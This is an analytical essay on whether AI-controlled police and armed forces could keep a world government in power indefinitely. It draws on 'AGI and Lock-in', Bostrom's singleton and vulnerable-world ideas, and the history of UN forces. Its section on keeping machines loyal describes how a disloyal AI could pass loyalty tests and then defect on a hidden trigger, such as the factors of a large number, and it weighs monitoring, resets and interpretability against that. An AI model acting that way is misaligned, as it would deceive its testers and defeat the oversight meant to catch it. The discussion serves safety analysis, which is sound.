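# Could AI-controlled police and armed forces sustain a lasting world government?

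## What a world authority would need, and why earlier ones had no force of their own

A world authority is a body that makes rules for all states and can enforce them. It could be a world government, a single state or coalition strong enough to dictate to everyone else, or a treaty body with forces of its own. The world has never had one. The League of Nations (1920) and the United Nations (1945) came closest, but both had rules against war and no army to enforce them. When either needed force, it had to ask member governments, which often refused.

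Some writers on artificial intelligence think AI could give a world authority the force that earlier ones lacked. They argue that such an authority lasts as long as nobody can defeat its enforcers, bribe them or turn them against it. Human soldiers and police, they say, have debts, home countries and opinions, so bribery and persuasion will always work on some of them. In their view, machines built only to carry out the authority's rules could not be bribed or persuaded, and an authority that could manufacture them in huge numbers would be very hard to defeat militarily. An automated force is a police force or army in which AI systems do the work and make the decisions now left to soldiers and officers. A remotely piloted drone doesn't qualify, because its pilot can still refuse orders.

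*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a long paper on the problems that very fast technological progress would bring, describes two routes to a global government. One country or coalition might become much stronger than the rest of the world combined and govern it in practice, with or without legal authority. Or the major powers might agree to stronger global institutions because they feared racing each other. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe a version of the first route that is common among experts, which they call the "dominance doctrine". It holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI can easily disarm all rivals and then maintain a world order that no one can challenge. They add that it is unclear whether the winning state could remain stable internally.

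### Singletons, AGI and lock-in

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the term "singleton" for the most secure form of world authority. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

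Bostrom's idea of a singleton is broader than world government. His examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, and a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else. The idea is also stricter than that of a world authority. A treaty body that reliably punished bomb-building would be a world authority, but it would not be a singleton if a large member could overthrow it.

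Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. It could coordinate an end to arms races that no state dares to quit alone. His main worry is that there would be no way out of a bad one, because no other states would exist. Today, a badly run state loses people to emigration and falls behind its competitors, and its citizens can see better conditions across the border.

Most arguments about how long a world government enforced by AI could last assume artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) use the term to mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, which would include the work of sergeants, generals and military judges. They claim that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and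 plausibly trillions, but they say much less about whether anyone will build them.

The claim depends on aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues the goals its makers meant it to have. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to build this yet, but suspect that enough time and effort would produce a solution. If no solution comes and people go on building stronger systems anyway, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge, so opponents of permanent government would have no reason to welcome that failure. Aligned AI could also serve bad ends, since an AI secret police that carried out a tyrant's every wish would be perfectly aligned with the tyrant.

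A world authority that never fell might also never change its rules, which would be one form of lock-in. Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), uses the term for a condition in which key aspects of civilization's future are "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues object that whether change is possible depends on who would be making it. For example, if machine police had the physical power to rewrite the world constitution they guarded, but were designed never to choose to, it would be unclear whether change was possible. They therefore define lock-in by what an observer could predict. A feature of the long-term future locks in at some moment if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and far less so afterwards, with a much smaller set of outcomes still having a real chance. They assume an extremely well-informed observer, as if it had watched millions of similar civilizations,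 so ordinary human ignorance about the future doesn't count as uncertainty.

Their definition of lock-in covers any event after which some important feature of the long-term future is far less open than before. They admit a drawback, which is that the definition doesn't distinguish a rash decision to freeze today's opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to a new argument. It also covers more than tyranny. Human extinction is a lock-in event, and so is a scattering of independent space colonies that makes global coordination permanently infeasible, which would lock in the absence of a world authority.

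### Why rulers depend on their enforcers

Rulers depend on other people to enforce their orders. An order to clear a square passes through a minister, a general, a colonel and several hundred people with rifles, and it fails if enough of them refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings, and that these supporters can abandon or overthrow them. A police force and army of loyal drones and robots would end that dependence.

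Finnveden and colleagues consider how AGI could protect a regime from coups and revolutions. Sometimes the army or the security services launch a coup themselves, or allow one they could have stopped. If AGI systems aligned with the regime's goals did all the critical jobs, nobody in those jobs could switch sides, and such coups would disappear. Rebels would then have to defeat forces that stayed loyal and fought. To stop them, the regime would need a large enough advantage in power, which depends on production and weapons.

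It is hard to say how much past instability loyal AI forces would have prevented. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, unpublished when they wrote, suggesting that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. If that is right, most dictators lose office to other people and few to old age, which fits the idea that disloyalty is the main problem to solve. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. A regime can therefore keep its army's loyalty for decades and still change its ideology each time a leader dies.

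A world authority with human troops has less control over them than a dictator has over his soldiers, who at least belong to one state. Soldiers on loan to a world body also answer to their home government, which decides their careers and can call them back.

### Article 43 and the forces that never arrived

Statesmen knew about this problem before the United Nations existed. *Completing the Collective Security Mechanism of the Charter* (Lopez-Claros, Dahl and Groff, 2020) traces it to the founding of the League of Nations, when a committee under the former French prime minister Léon Bourgeois asked for an international army or, failing that, national contingents at the League's service under a permanent staff. The British and American delegations opposed it. President Wilson argued that the American public would never accept foreign inspection of its military. France tried again in 1932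 with a plan to reserve major weapons for use under a League mandate and to create an international police force. Albert Einstein welcomed the plan but objected to its call for training militias, and he thought the force should not consist of "national troop units which are dependent on their own governments".

The League did field one force, made up of about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers. They arrived in December 1934 in the Saar, a territory under League rule, to supervise a vote on its future. They got on well with each other and with the Saarlanders and never fired a shot. The mission was a success, though the soldiers faced a boycott by local Nazis, not an army.

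The UN Charter of 1945 was supposed to do better. In Article 43, every member promised to supply the Security Council with troops on request, on terms that special agreements would set. The drafters considered the article fundamental, but the promise depended on those agreements, and the members never concluded any.

The job of preparing them fell to the Military Staff Committee, which Article 47 created from the chiefs of staff of the Council's five permanent members. The United States estimated that it alone would supply twenty divisions (over 300,000 troops), 1,250 bombers, 2,250 fighters and a very large navy. The Soviet Union insisted that all the great powers contribute equally, whatever their size. Equal shares would have limited each member to what the weakest of the five could provide, while unequal shares would have made the force mostly American. By 1948 the committee was deadlocked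 over whose troops would make up the force, not over whether those troops would fight or obey. Lopez-Claros and colleagues note that the committee has never played the role the Charter gave it.

Smaller schemes did little better. In 1948 the first UN Secretary-General, Trygve Lie, proposed a guard of up to 5,000 internationally recruited soldiers, mainly to watch over truces and plebiscites, and said it would not be a striking force. The Soviet Union objected strongly and the United States, Britain and France had reservations, so Lie cut the proposed guard to 800. He then proposed a legion of volunteers, which his successor dropped in 1954.

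So the Security Council continued to rely on troops lent by member states. It could authorize the defence of South Korea in 1950 only because the Soviet delegate was absent, and the United States led the war. When the Council decided to expand its mission in Rwanda in May 1994, during the genocide, 19 governments had troops on standby for the UN, but none agreed to send them. Afterwards the Secretary-General asked 60 governments for soldiers to protect refugees in the camps in Zaire and got none. Lopez-Claros and colleagues blame much of this record on the double chain of command. Peacekeepers report to their own governments as well as to the UN, and those governments want to avoid casualties in wars that their voters regard as distant.

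The Baruch Plan of 1946 tried to solve the problem through law. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or control all dangerous atomic activity, from uranium mining onwards, and inspect all other atomic activity. Violators would be punished swiftly, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed before the controls were set up, and it refused to give up its veto. A majority of the commission voted for the plan at the end of 1946, but it was never adopted.

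Even as written, the plan removed the veto over punishment without settling who would carry it out. The atomic authority was to have inspectors and plants, but no army. If a great power had been caught building bombs in secret, punishing it would have meant the other members going to war with it, each on the decision of its own government.

### Clark and Sohn's peace force

The most thorough attempt to close that gap came from two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn. Clark had advised the US Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, who sent him home in 1944 and asked him to find a way to stop all future wars. In 1958 Clark and Sohn published *World Peace Through World Law*, a complete redraft of the UN Charter. Baratta calls it a minimalist plan of world government in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, because it aimed to abolish war and left most other human problems alone.

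The document still proposed drastic changes. The peoples of the world would elect the General Assembly, and an Executive Council without a veto would replace the Security Council. Nations would disband all their armies over ten years, leaving a UN Peace Force as the only military force on earth. If the Assembly decided that milder measures could not keep the peace, it would be *obliged* to use the force, whereas the existing Charter says only that the Security Council "may" act.

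The Peace Force was fairly small. Johnstone, in *Why We Need an International Standing Civilian Protection Service*, gives its strength as 200,000 to 600,000, citing the 1966 edition. The American contribution under Article 43 alone would have fallen inside that range. The numbers work only because everyone else would have disarmed, and for the same reason the force would have been terrifying in the wrong hands. Clark and Sohn knew this, and much of their design deals with it. *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965), an article from a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, lists the safeguards in their 1960 edition:

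- No country's nationals could make up more than 3 per cent of the force.
- Nationals of the twelve most populous states, including the Soviet Union, the United States, China and India, could not serve in the top command.
- The force could have no bases in those twelve states. Its main bases would stand on easily defensible islands or peninsulas, and Sohn later suggested places such as Malta, Iceland and Zanzibar.

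Sohn also worried that a popular commander might make himself a Caesar, so he proposed giving command to a committee of five or seven people, preferably all from small nations, with a majority from outside the Cold War blocs.

The 1965 article harshly criticizes nearly all of this. It finds no evidence that a committee can command an army, or that small nations would have people with the right experience. It also doubts that soldiers from everywhere would hold together, since military morale has normally grown out of a national culture. The French Foreign Legion, which some people had offered as a counterexample, served France, in French, under mostly French officers, and the French government still decided in 1961 to disband paratroop battalions that it thought might mutiny. The article observes that an army can keep its whole command structure after the power to command has gone.

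These objections are strong against the force Clark and Sohn proposed. They do less to explain why nobody built it, since the plan never got far enough to have units that could mutiny. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on the outlines of general disarmament, including a UN peace force, in September 1961, and in 1962 the United States presented its own staged version at a conference in Geneva. Baratta thinks the insecurities of a world without order then overwhelmed the effort, and names the Cuban missile crisis and the Vietnam War among the events that made people forget it.

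### Loyalty and command

An automated force might fix much of what went wrong in this history. If the machines worked as their makers intended, the UN would not have needed 19 governments to risk their soldiers in Rwanda, and no government would have had to fear casualties. Clark and Sohn's 3 per cent rule would lose its original purpose, because a robot has no nationality in the sense that a recruit does. Poor morale and mutiny would no longer be risks. This would remove perhaps the worst of the weaknesses that the 1965 article found in the human force.

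According to the article, a force that no state can challenge must also not depend on any state that could withhold facilities or supplies. AI would probably make this harder to achieve. Infantry can live off local food for a while, but an army of AI systems needs chips, electricity, data centres and software. A few countries currently control most of the supply of advanced chips, and island bases would not do much to reduce the force's dependence on them.

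Replacing soldiers with machines would not settle who commands a world force. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom the 1965 article cites, pointed out that such a force must have a strategy unless it is purely ceremonial. Someone has to decide what it is for, which threats count and whom it should be ready to fight, and whoever decides that has a large say in world politics. The argument in the Military Staff Committee in the 1940s would have been much the same if the twenty American divisions had been robots, because the Soviet delegates would have asked who built them and who gave them their orders. Finnveden and colleagues similarly regard agreement with other actors as a significantly larger obstacle than cost. When they say that an institution could last for millions of years, they assume that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers has already agreed to set it up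 and arm it. They also speculate that AI might make such an agreement easier to reach by enforcing a compromise that the parties could not otherwise trust each other to keep.

A state that won the kind of dominance Amadori and colleagues describe could skip the agreement and take command by conquest. Bostrom warns that trying to create a singleton by force while others still have significant power could itself be costly and dangerous.

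If a world government is to be formed by agreement rather than conquest, automation may make that agreement harder to reach. Divided loyalty did much to weaken the forces that the UN borrowed, but it also protected the governments that lent them. A government that agreed to supply troops under Article 43 could still bring them home if it later lost the argument over how to use them. Clark and Sohn's plan would have removed that right, though a government could still hope that soldiers from many countries would refuse an outrageous order. With a fully automated force, it would have neither safeguard, so it would have to get the terms of command right before it signed.

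## A constitution enforced by machines

One way to settle the terms of command before anyone signs is to write them into a constitution and build machines that obey the text instead of any person. *AGI and Lock-in* contains the fullest argument that this could work. The philosopher William MacAskill condensed the argument into a short set of steps in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI.

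To make the idea vivid, MacAskill first assumes that a global hegemon exists after AGI. It could be a country, a company, an alliance or a world government, as long as its military power dominates everyone else's. The hegemon wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely, and it takes four steps:

1. It aligns an AGI to the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has enforcing it as its goal.
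2. It gives the AGI the power to enforce the constitution. The AGI could run the country outright. Alternatively, engineers could design every military and police machine to obey the constitution, prevent violations and consult the AGI when the meaning is unclear. Preventing violations would include watching for anyone who tries to build military machines with other loyalties.
3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves) in many places, so that losing one copy doesn't matter.
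4. It reloads the original AGI to check its successors, because the machines doing the daily work change as they learn.

MacAskill compares the fourth step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and asking them what the US Constitution means, instead of leaving the question to the Supreme Court. Finnveden and colleagues use the Bible to explain why a written text alone isn't enough. Its writers didn't record enough of their views for anyone now to find out what they would have thought about dilemmas that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer new questions. It might be an emulation of a human brain on a computer, or an AGI that had spent a long time asking the founders how to interpret their rules in strange cases.

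The rules could be almost anything. Finnveden and colleagues mention keeping civilization's decisions democratic, banning certain weapons of mass destruction, revering a particular religion, and always doing what some group of people would have wanted. A constitution could also allow amendments by vote, so the machines would not have to keep every law fixed. According to MacAskill, a single country could use the same method at home, and two countries could use it to bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify the other's machines.

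The hegemon wouldn't need perfect stability on the first day. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can secure their power for only ten years. They use those ten years to secure another twenty, then use the twenty to secure another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because the periods double, seventeen of them would last more than a million years. If each had a 95 per cent chance of success, the government would have about a 42 per cent chance of surviving all seventeen. Its chances would keep falling after that, so to last indefinitely it would have to make each period safer than the one before.

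### Four reasons governments have fallen

No government has lasted for more than a tiny fraction of a million years. Finnveden and colleagues list four things that have destabilized states and argue that each could disappear, so past instability is weak evidence about a world with AGI. They don't claim that the list is complete.

The first threat to a lasting regime is foreign intervention. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Foreigners can also weaken a regime without intervening. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would by definition have no foreigners to fear, at least on Earth, so the question is whether one can form. Finnveden and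 colleagues point out that world government hasn't been technologically possible for very long, so its absence until now is only weak evidence that it can't.

Human leaders also age, die and hand power to people with different ideas, while in democracies each new generation brings new opinions. AGI systems wouldn't age, and an assassin couldn't get rid of one that had copies all over the world. MacAskill gives the example of Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that such a government might not stay united for long, because human goals are partly selfish and each copy would want things for itself. This is one reason Finnveden and colleagues prefer newly designed AI to copies of people.

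New technology has changed values as well as governments. Farming brought larger groups of people together and favoured hierarchy, which probably made people more willing to accept it, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when a society has made every major invention. Finnveden and colleagues think the changes could lose their political effect much earlier, because an invention that favours one group's values matters politically when groups are so closely matched that a small advantage can decide who wins. They find it implausible that any invention would help a powerless faction enough to overthrow a coalition that already dominates and can make as many loyal machines as it likes.

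The fourth cause is rebellion, which a regime could face even if its own forces posed no risk of a coup. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could build enough AI systems to assign one to watch each person, at a cost they think it could afford. They suspect that much less surveillance would be enough, since the institution would mainly have to stop people from acquiring weapons that could threaten it and from escaping into uninhabited space to build a rival. MacAskill thinks a dictator might not need surveillance. If most future beings are AI systems, and their makers can choose their preferences, a ruler could fill the world with subjects who sincerely approve of him.

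Most of these answers assume that the world government is already dominant. A power that controls every army has no invaders to fear, and neither inventors nor rebels can easily catch up with it. Machines by themselves would remove only two of the problems, the death of leaders and the disloyalty of soldiers. Both are important, but solving them doesn't explain how the hegemon became dominant.

Natural disasters are a smaller concern. Finnveden and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimate of about a 1 in 10,000 chance that a natural disaster will cause human extinction or irreversible collapse this century. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole planet mainly by throwing up dust that blocks the sun and kills plants. Machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy, and human diseases wouldn't affect them.

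### Storage errors and value drift

Computer storage errors could change the text of the constitution. The usual protection is to store several copies of each bit (a 0 or 1) and use the value most of them share. When a summary of the paper appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2022, a reader named Trammell asked how much extra storage it would take to keep a petabyte (a million gigabytes) free of errors for a billion years.

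Finnveden estimated, in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, how much storage it would take to preserve a petabyte of data for a billion years. He assumed that ordinary computer memory has about 1.5 errors per 100 billion bits per day, which gives a single unprotected bit a 0.4 per cent chance of surviving that long. With three copies of each bit, corrected daily by majority vote, the petabyte would still end up with about a million errors. With five copies, it would have a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving without any. Finnveden then added four backup sites to protect against earthquakes and accidental deletion, which brought the total to 25 times the original storage.

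Trammell wondered whether this would weaken a civilization that had competitors. Finnveden replied that it would take few resources if only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, needed so much protection. This part of the argument looks strong because a few more copies would make up for even a much higher failure rate, as long as the errors were independent.

Error correction keeps the stored text intact, but it can't stop a machine's goals from changing as the machine learns. Philosophers and AI researchers use the term "value drift" for gradual, unintended changes in goals. A machine that enforces a constitution has to learn about new weapons, crimes and countries. Humans seem to store their values in a tangle of intuitions and habits of thought, so new experiences can change those values. Finnveden and colleagues think the same may be true of AGI.

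Goals also depend on concepts whose meaning can change. Suppose the constitution bans private armies, and a company leases out repair robots that could fight if reprogrammed. The machines have to decide whether the company owns an army, and after many such decisions "army" may no longer mean what the founders had in mind.

Goal drift would hardly matter if engineers could keep an AGI's goals in a separate file that learning never changed. Jim Buhler made this point in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, and Finnveden agreed that storing the file safely would then be enough. He had written most of the paper with the harder case in mind, where learning can change the goals.

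### Keeping the machines loyal

The simplest defence is to reset the machines often. A police robot that directs traffic doesn't need to remember last year, so its operators could restore it every night to a state they had tested thoroughly. It would then have only a day to drift, and the tests would have to cover only a day's worth of experience.

An AI serving as a general or a weapons researcher needs a longer memory. Finnveden and colleagues propose that less experienced copies of the AI supervise it. A supervisor might not understand every decision, but it could block anything catastrophic. For example, an AI researcher might think about a problem for months, but copies that had spent much less time on it would have to approve each new design.

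For the most important questions, the institution would start up fresh copies of the original AGI to act as judges. These copies would have to learn the facts of the case, and whoever selects the facts can influence the verdict. The institution would therefore give each copy a different summary, with the evidence and arguments in a different order, and let the copies compare their views. If the verdict changed with the order of the arguments, something would be wrong by the judges' own standards. Another warning sign would be if a fresh copy heard a fair summary of an experienced copy's plans and concluded that the plans broke a rule the fresh copy never wanted broken.

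The institution also has to choose who interprets the constitution. Each machine could interpret the text itself, or a central judge could interpret it while the other machines tried to do what the judge wanted. Finnveden and colleagues lean towards the central judge if the constitution is complex. Inspectors could compare a machine's predictions of the judge's answers with the answers the judge actually gives, and a machine that was unsure would ask the judge. Machines in different regions would also be less likely to develop rival interpretations and fight over them. But a lone judge would be a single point of failure, so they suggest having several interpreters settle their disagreements before the other machines act.

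Loyalty tests would put copies of a machine into simulated crises, such as a plot that a loyal machine ought to report. A disloyal machine might behave well only because it recognized the test. Finnveden and colleagues answer that the testers would normally be at least as capable as the machine, so they would notice any clue it could use. That answer fails if the institution wants machines more capable than its testers, but the institution could then improve the machines in small steps and have many fast testers check each decision.

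Testers can't simulate some situations. A disloyal machine could wait for a signal that it can recognize but the testers can't produce, such as the two prime factors of a number too large for them to factor in any practical amount of time. The machine could check the factors quickly by multiplying them. It would pass every test, then betray the institution when someone showed it the factors.

Inspectors would have to read the internal computations of a machine like that to catch it. If they understood those computations, they could see whether the machine was trying to work out if it was being tested, or change its beliefs so that it took the test for a real situation. Finnveden and colleagues cite a team at OpenAI that managed, with a lot of work, to understand a small part of one neural network in great detail. Humans couldn't do this for every part of a large network, but thousands of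 AGI copies might. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for highly transparent AGI could eventually develop it.

If an argument kept destabilizing the AI systems, the institution could prevent them from being exposed to it. It could also ban philosophy or, at the extreme, halt all technological and social change so that no new questions came up. Finnveden and colleagues also acknowledge that if AI systems have moral standing, constant resets and stress tests might seriously harm them.

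### Fifteen judges with the same flaw

Majority voting works very well against random errors. Suppose 15 copies of the AGI judge a case, and each has a 5 per cent chance of getting it wrong, independently of the others. The majority is wrong only if at least eight copies err, which happens about 2 times in 10 million.

Now suppose the copies also share a flaw that misleads all of them in 1 per cent of cases. In the other 99 per cent, they err independently as before. The table shows how often the majority would be wrong.

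| Copies voting | Independent errors only | With a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.11% |
| 15 | 0.00002% | 1.00% |

Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate in the last column below 1 per cent. If the court decided a million cases a year, independent errors would produce about one wrong verdict every five years. The shared flaw would produce 10,000 a year, all of them unanimous, so no dissent would signal the error. An enemy who discovered the flaw could do much more damage by bringing cases designed to trigger it.

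This is a correlated failure, in which many copies fail together because they have the same flaw. If the flaw was in the original, resets don't help, because each one restores it, and fresh copies make poor supervisors because they have it too. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only as a guard against drift that is effectively random, and rely on varied summaries, testing and inspection for the rest. Those methods could lower the 1 per cent, but nobody knows by how much. Judges built by separate teams using different methods would probably share fewer flaws than copies would, but when they disagreed, the institution would have to decide which design was faithful to the constitution.

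Wei Dai raised a similar problem in the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*. He imagined a civilization committed to maximizing pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but it is convincing because of a reasoning flaw that is widespread in the civilization. The civilization adopts the design and ends up pursuing something its founders never intended, while believing it has stayed faithful to its commitment. Wei Dai didn't see how anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked all such arguments.

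Finnveden broadly agreed. He suggested repeating the reasoning under many conditions and having many people and AI systems review it, and he guessed that a competent, open-minded civilization would usually get things right in the end. He wrote that a civilization that insisted on a filter could be "unreasonably conservative" and let none of its AI systems do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, but that this seemed like a bad idea. Wei Dai doubted that a civilization could stop philosophy while still developing technology, since deciding how to use a new technology safely often raises philosophical questions. A court enforcing a constitution would have the same difficulty whenever an invention produced a case that the founders hadn't foreseen.

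### Confidence and assumptions

Finnveden and colleagues consider the argument solid that an institution could preserve its goals as information and, once dominant, hold off disasters and challengers. They are somewhat less certain that it could align AGI and prevent drift. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they can't show that they have identified every source of drift.

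They are most confident that an institution could last for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by stagnating completely. To last for trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth, which requires more technology, and it might meet aliens at least as powerful as itself. Leaving aliens aside, they think a trillion-year society is more likely than not to be possible, and they find the case for a chance of at least 20 per cent fairly robust.

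Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will or should build one. They acknowledge that almost nobody might want one whose goals they couldn't later change. MacAskill, however, thinks it reasonably likely that a hegemon will arise in the decades after AGI, because AI that improves itself faster and faster could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He also thinks that whoever gains such power will probably try to keep it, as rulers usually have.

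Another reader, Michael Plant, found it odd that the argument takes alignment for granted, since many people who worry about AI expect alignment to fail and the paper is about the dangers if it succeeds. Finnveden replied that even pessimists think the problem has a solution. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists, who believes that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky fears that, without such a textbook, they will have to get it right on the first critical try.

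*AGI and Lock-in* also argues that a permanent institution needs only a fairly easy form of alignment. AI of roughly human ability would be enough, and its values could differ slightly from those of its makers. The institution could use slow, expensive methods, because a dominant power could forbid everyone else from running faster, unaligned systems. But it could do this only after becoming dominant. If it became dominant by winning a race, it probably used AI that it had little time to study. It would then have to trust those systems to build their more carefully tested replacements, and a hidden fault in the first generation could pass into the constitution's original judge. An authority formed by agreement, before anyone had won the race, would have a better chance of avoiding this.

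Finnveden conceded in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in* that competition among several powers could prevent lock-in in practice. He still gave a non-trivial probability to a dominant institution, and thought that competing powers might agree on a stable compromise or, if defence were much easier than attack, each become stable separately. He admitted that he thought these outcomes possible largely because they sounded plausible and he had heard no great argument for a particular alternative. Those are reasonable grounds for taking the idea seriously but weak support for a forecast.

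Even with dominance and alignment assumed, the authors' main uncertainty about challengers is cybersecurity. They worry that a hack that would cause little trouble in a decentralized world could cause worldwide trouble in one with highly centralized power. This worry is especially serious for an automated force, because a hacker who finds a fault in one police robot's software may have found it in all of them, while a rebel who bribes a colonel gains only a regiment. Storing the constitution on five continents wouldn't help if the same attack worked at every site. The institution could run different software in different places, but it would then have more systems to test and keep loyal.

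### Objections to immortal institutions

People also disagree about whether an institution could avoid decay even if its machines stayed loyal. Two commenters debated this in April 2024 under Leong's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024), a forum post that linked to a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. Matthew Barnett argued that no civilization has ever had much central control over its culture. He expected cultural and evolutionary forces to push values far from where they started, even if people aligned their AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt replied that the main counterargument is that groups in power can now become immortal, since digital minds will be possible, citing *AGI and Lock-in*.

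Barnett accepted that AGI could make some forms of lock-in more likely, but he objected to the idea of groups that never change, die or rot, and that keep roughly the same power over very long periods. He thought strong forms of lock-in were plausible but unlikely. He also leaned against deliberately aiming for lock-in, partly because it might restrict innovation and cause "system rot on a large scale". He referred readers to the economist Robin Hanson's writing on how a world government could rot.

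Barnett's history is right, but no past ruler could reset his officials or consult the original author of the law, and Barnett doesn't explain how rot would get past those defences. The rules themselves might decay. Machines might apply a constitution faithfully for centuries and, as the economy and the population changed, add exceptions and procedures until it worked badly for everyone. With no rival states to take advantage, the authority could remain in power long after it had stopped being useful. That outcome would be compatible with what Finnveden and colleagues claim about survival.

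In the discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Wei Dai's last objection was that if the only workable way to achieve lock-in threw away 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, that would be more important to know than the fact that lock-in was technologically feasible. Complete stagnation, the method Finnveden and colleagues trust most, might well involve a loss of that kind. A government deciding whether to hand its army over to a machine-enforced constitution would want to know how long the arrangement could last if it also left room for new inventions and ideas, and Finnveden and colleagues are less confident about that case.

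## Worldwide policing to prevent catastrophe

Governments would need a strong reason to accept an authority whose police could act inside every country. One reason, from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is that someone may invent a technology that lets a few people or states wreck civilization, and stopping them might take worldwide policing.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, and it can't put a ball back.

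Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. In the alternative history, a government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists elsewhere would rediscover the method. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. The threat of punishment wouldn't deter people who wanted to destroy a city no matter what happened to them. Bostrom calls such people the "apocalyptic residual" and finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million. In a world of 8 billion, that would be more than 8,000 people.

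### The hypothesis and its four types of vulnerability

According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The world is roughly in that condition now. States can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. There is also no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People and governments have a wide range of motives, including a lot of self-interest.

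He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He sets the bar below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in how the world is governed. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

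Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable:

- Type 1, "easy nukes": mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual is enough to bring it about. A disease that five semi-skilled people could make in a year would qualify if a single release could kill billions.
- Type 2a, "safe first strike": powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilization and have an incentive to do it. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which missile submarines were easy to track and launches hard to detect, so that whoever struck first would survive almost unharmed.
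- Type 2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each gain by doing a little damage, and the damage adds up to devastation. His example is a climate so sensitive to carbon dioxide that the world would warm by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C.
- Type 0, "surprising strangelets": a technology has a hidden risk, and people who are well coordinated and reasonably careful cause a disaster by accident. A physics experiment might, for example, start a reaction that converts the whole planet into an exotic form of matter.

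The last type is less far-fetched than it sounds, because scientists have made large errors about dangerous experiments before. In 1954 American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two isotopes of lithium in the bomb wouldn't contribute to the yield.

### Why policing needs global governance

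Bostrom first considers less drastic remedies. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe, because it would mean permanent stagnation. Making people less destructive would help surprisingly little. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from Type 1 technologies by only about 5 to 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a given technology would need one willing person, a thousand or a million. This estimate assumes that the uncertainty covers between three and six factors of ten, each equally likely.

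That leaves two remedies that could work against many technologies. One is preventive policing good enough to catch almost anyone who starts preparing an act of mass destruction. The other is global governance that can make states cooperate even when they have strong incentives not to.

Policing alone would do little to prevent a first strike that was safe for the attacker, since the governments that controlled the police would be the ones to launch it. Bostrom notes that better social control may even have made wars worse, because the bloodiest wars depended on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. A global authority, however, could order every state to dismantle its nuclear weapons, and could send inspectors to check that they had.

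Global governance alone wouldn't stop a lone attacker with a homemade disease. Every country would also have to watch its own people, and a single country that refused could become a haven for anyone planning an attack. Bostrom points out that such a country might be admirable in other respects and might refuse because its constitution protects privacy. A world authority would then have to override that constitution or leave other countries exposed to attack.

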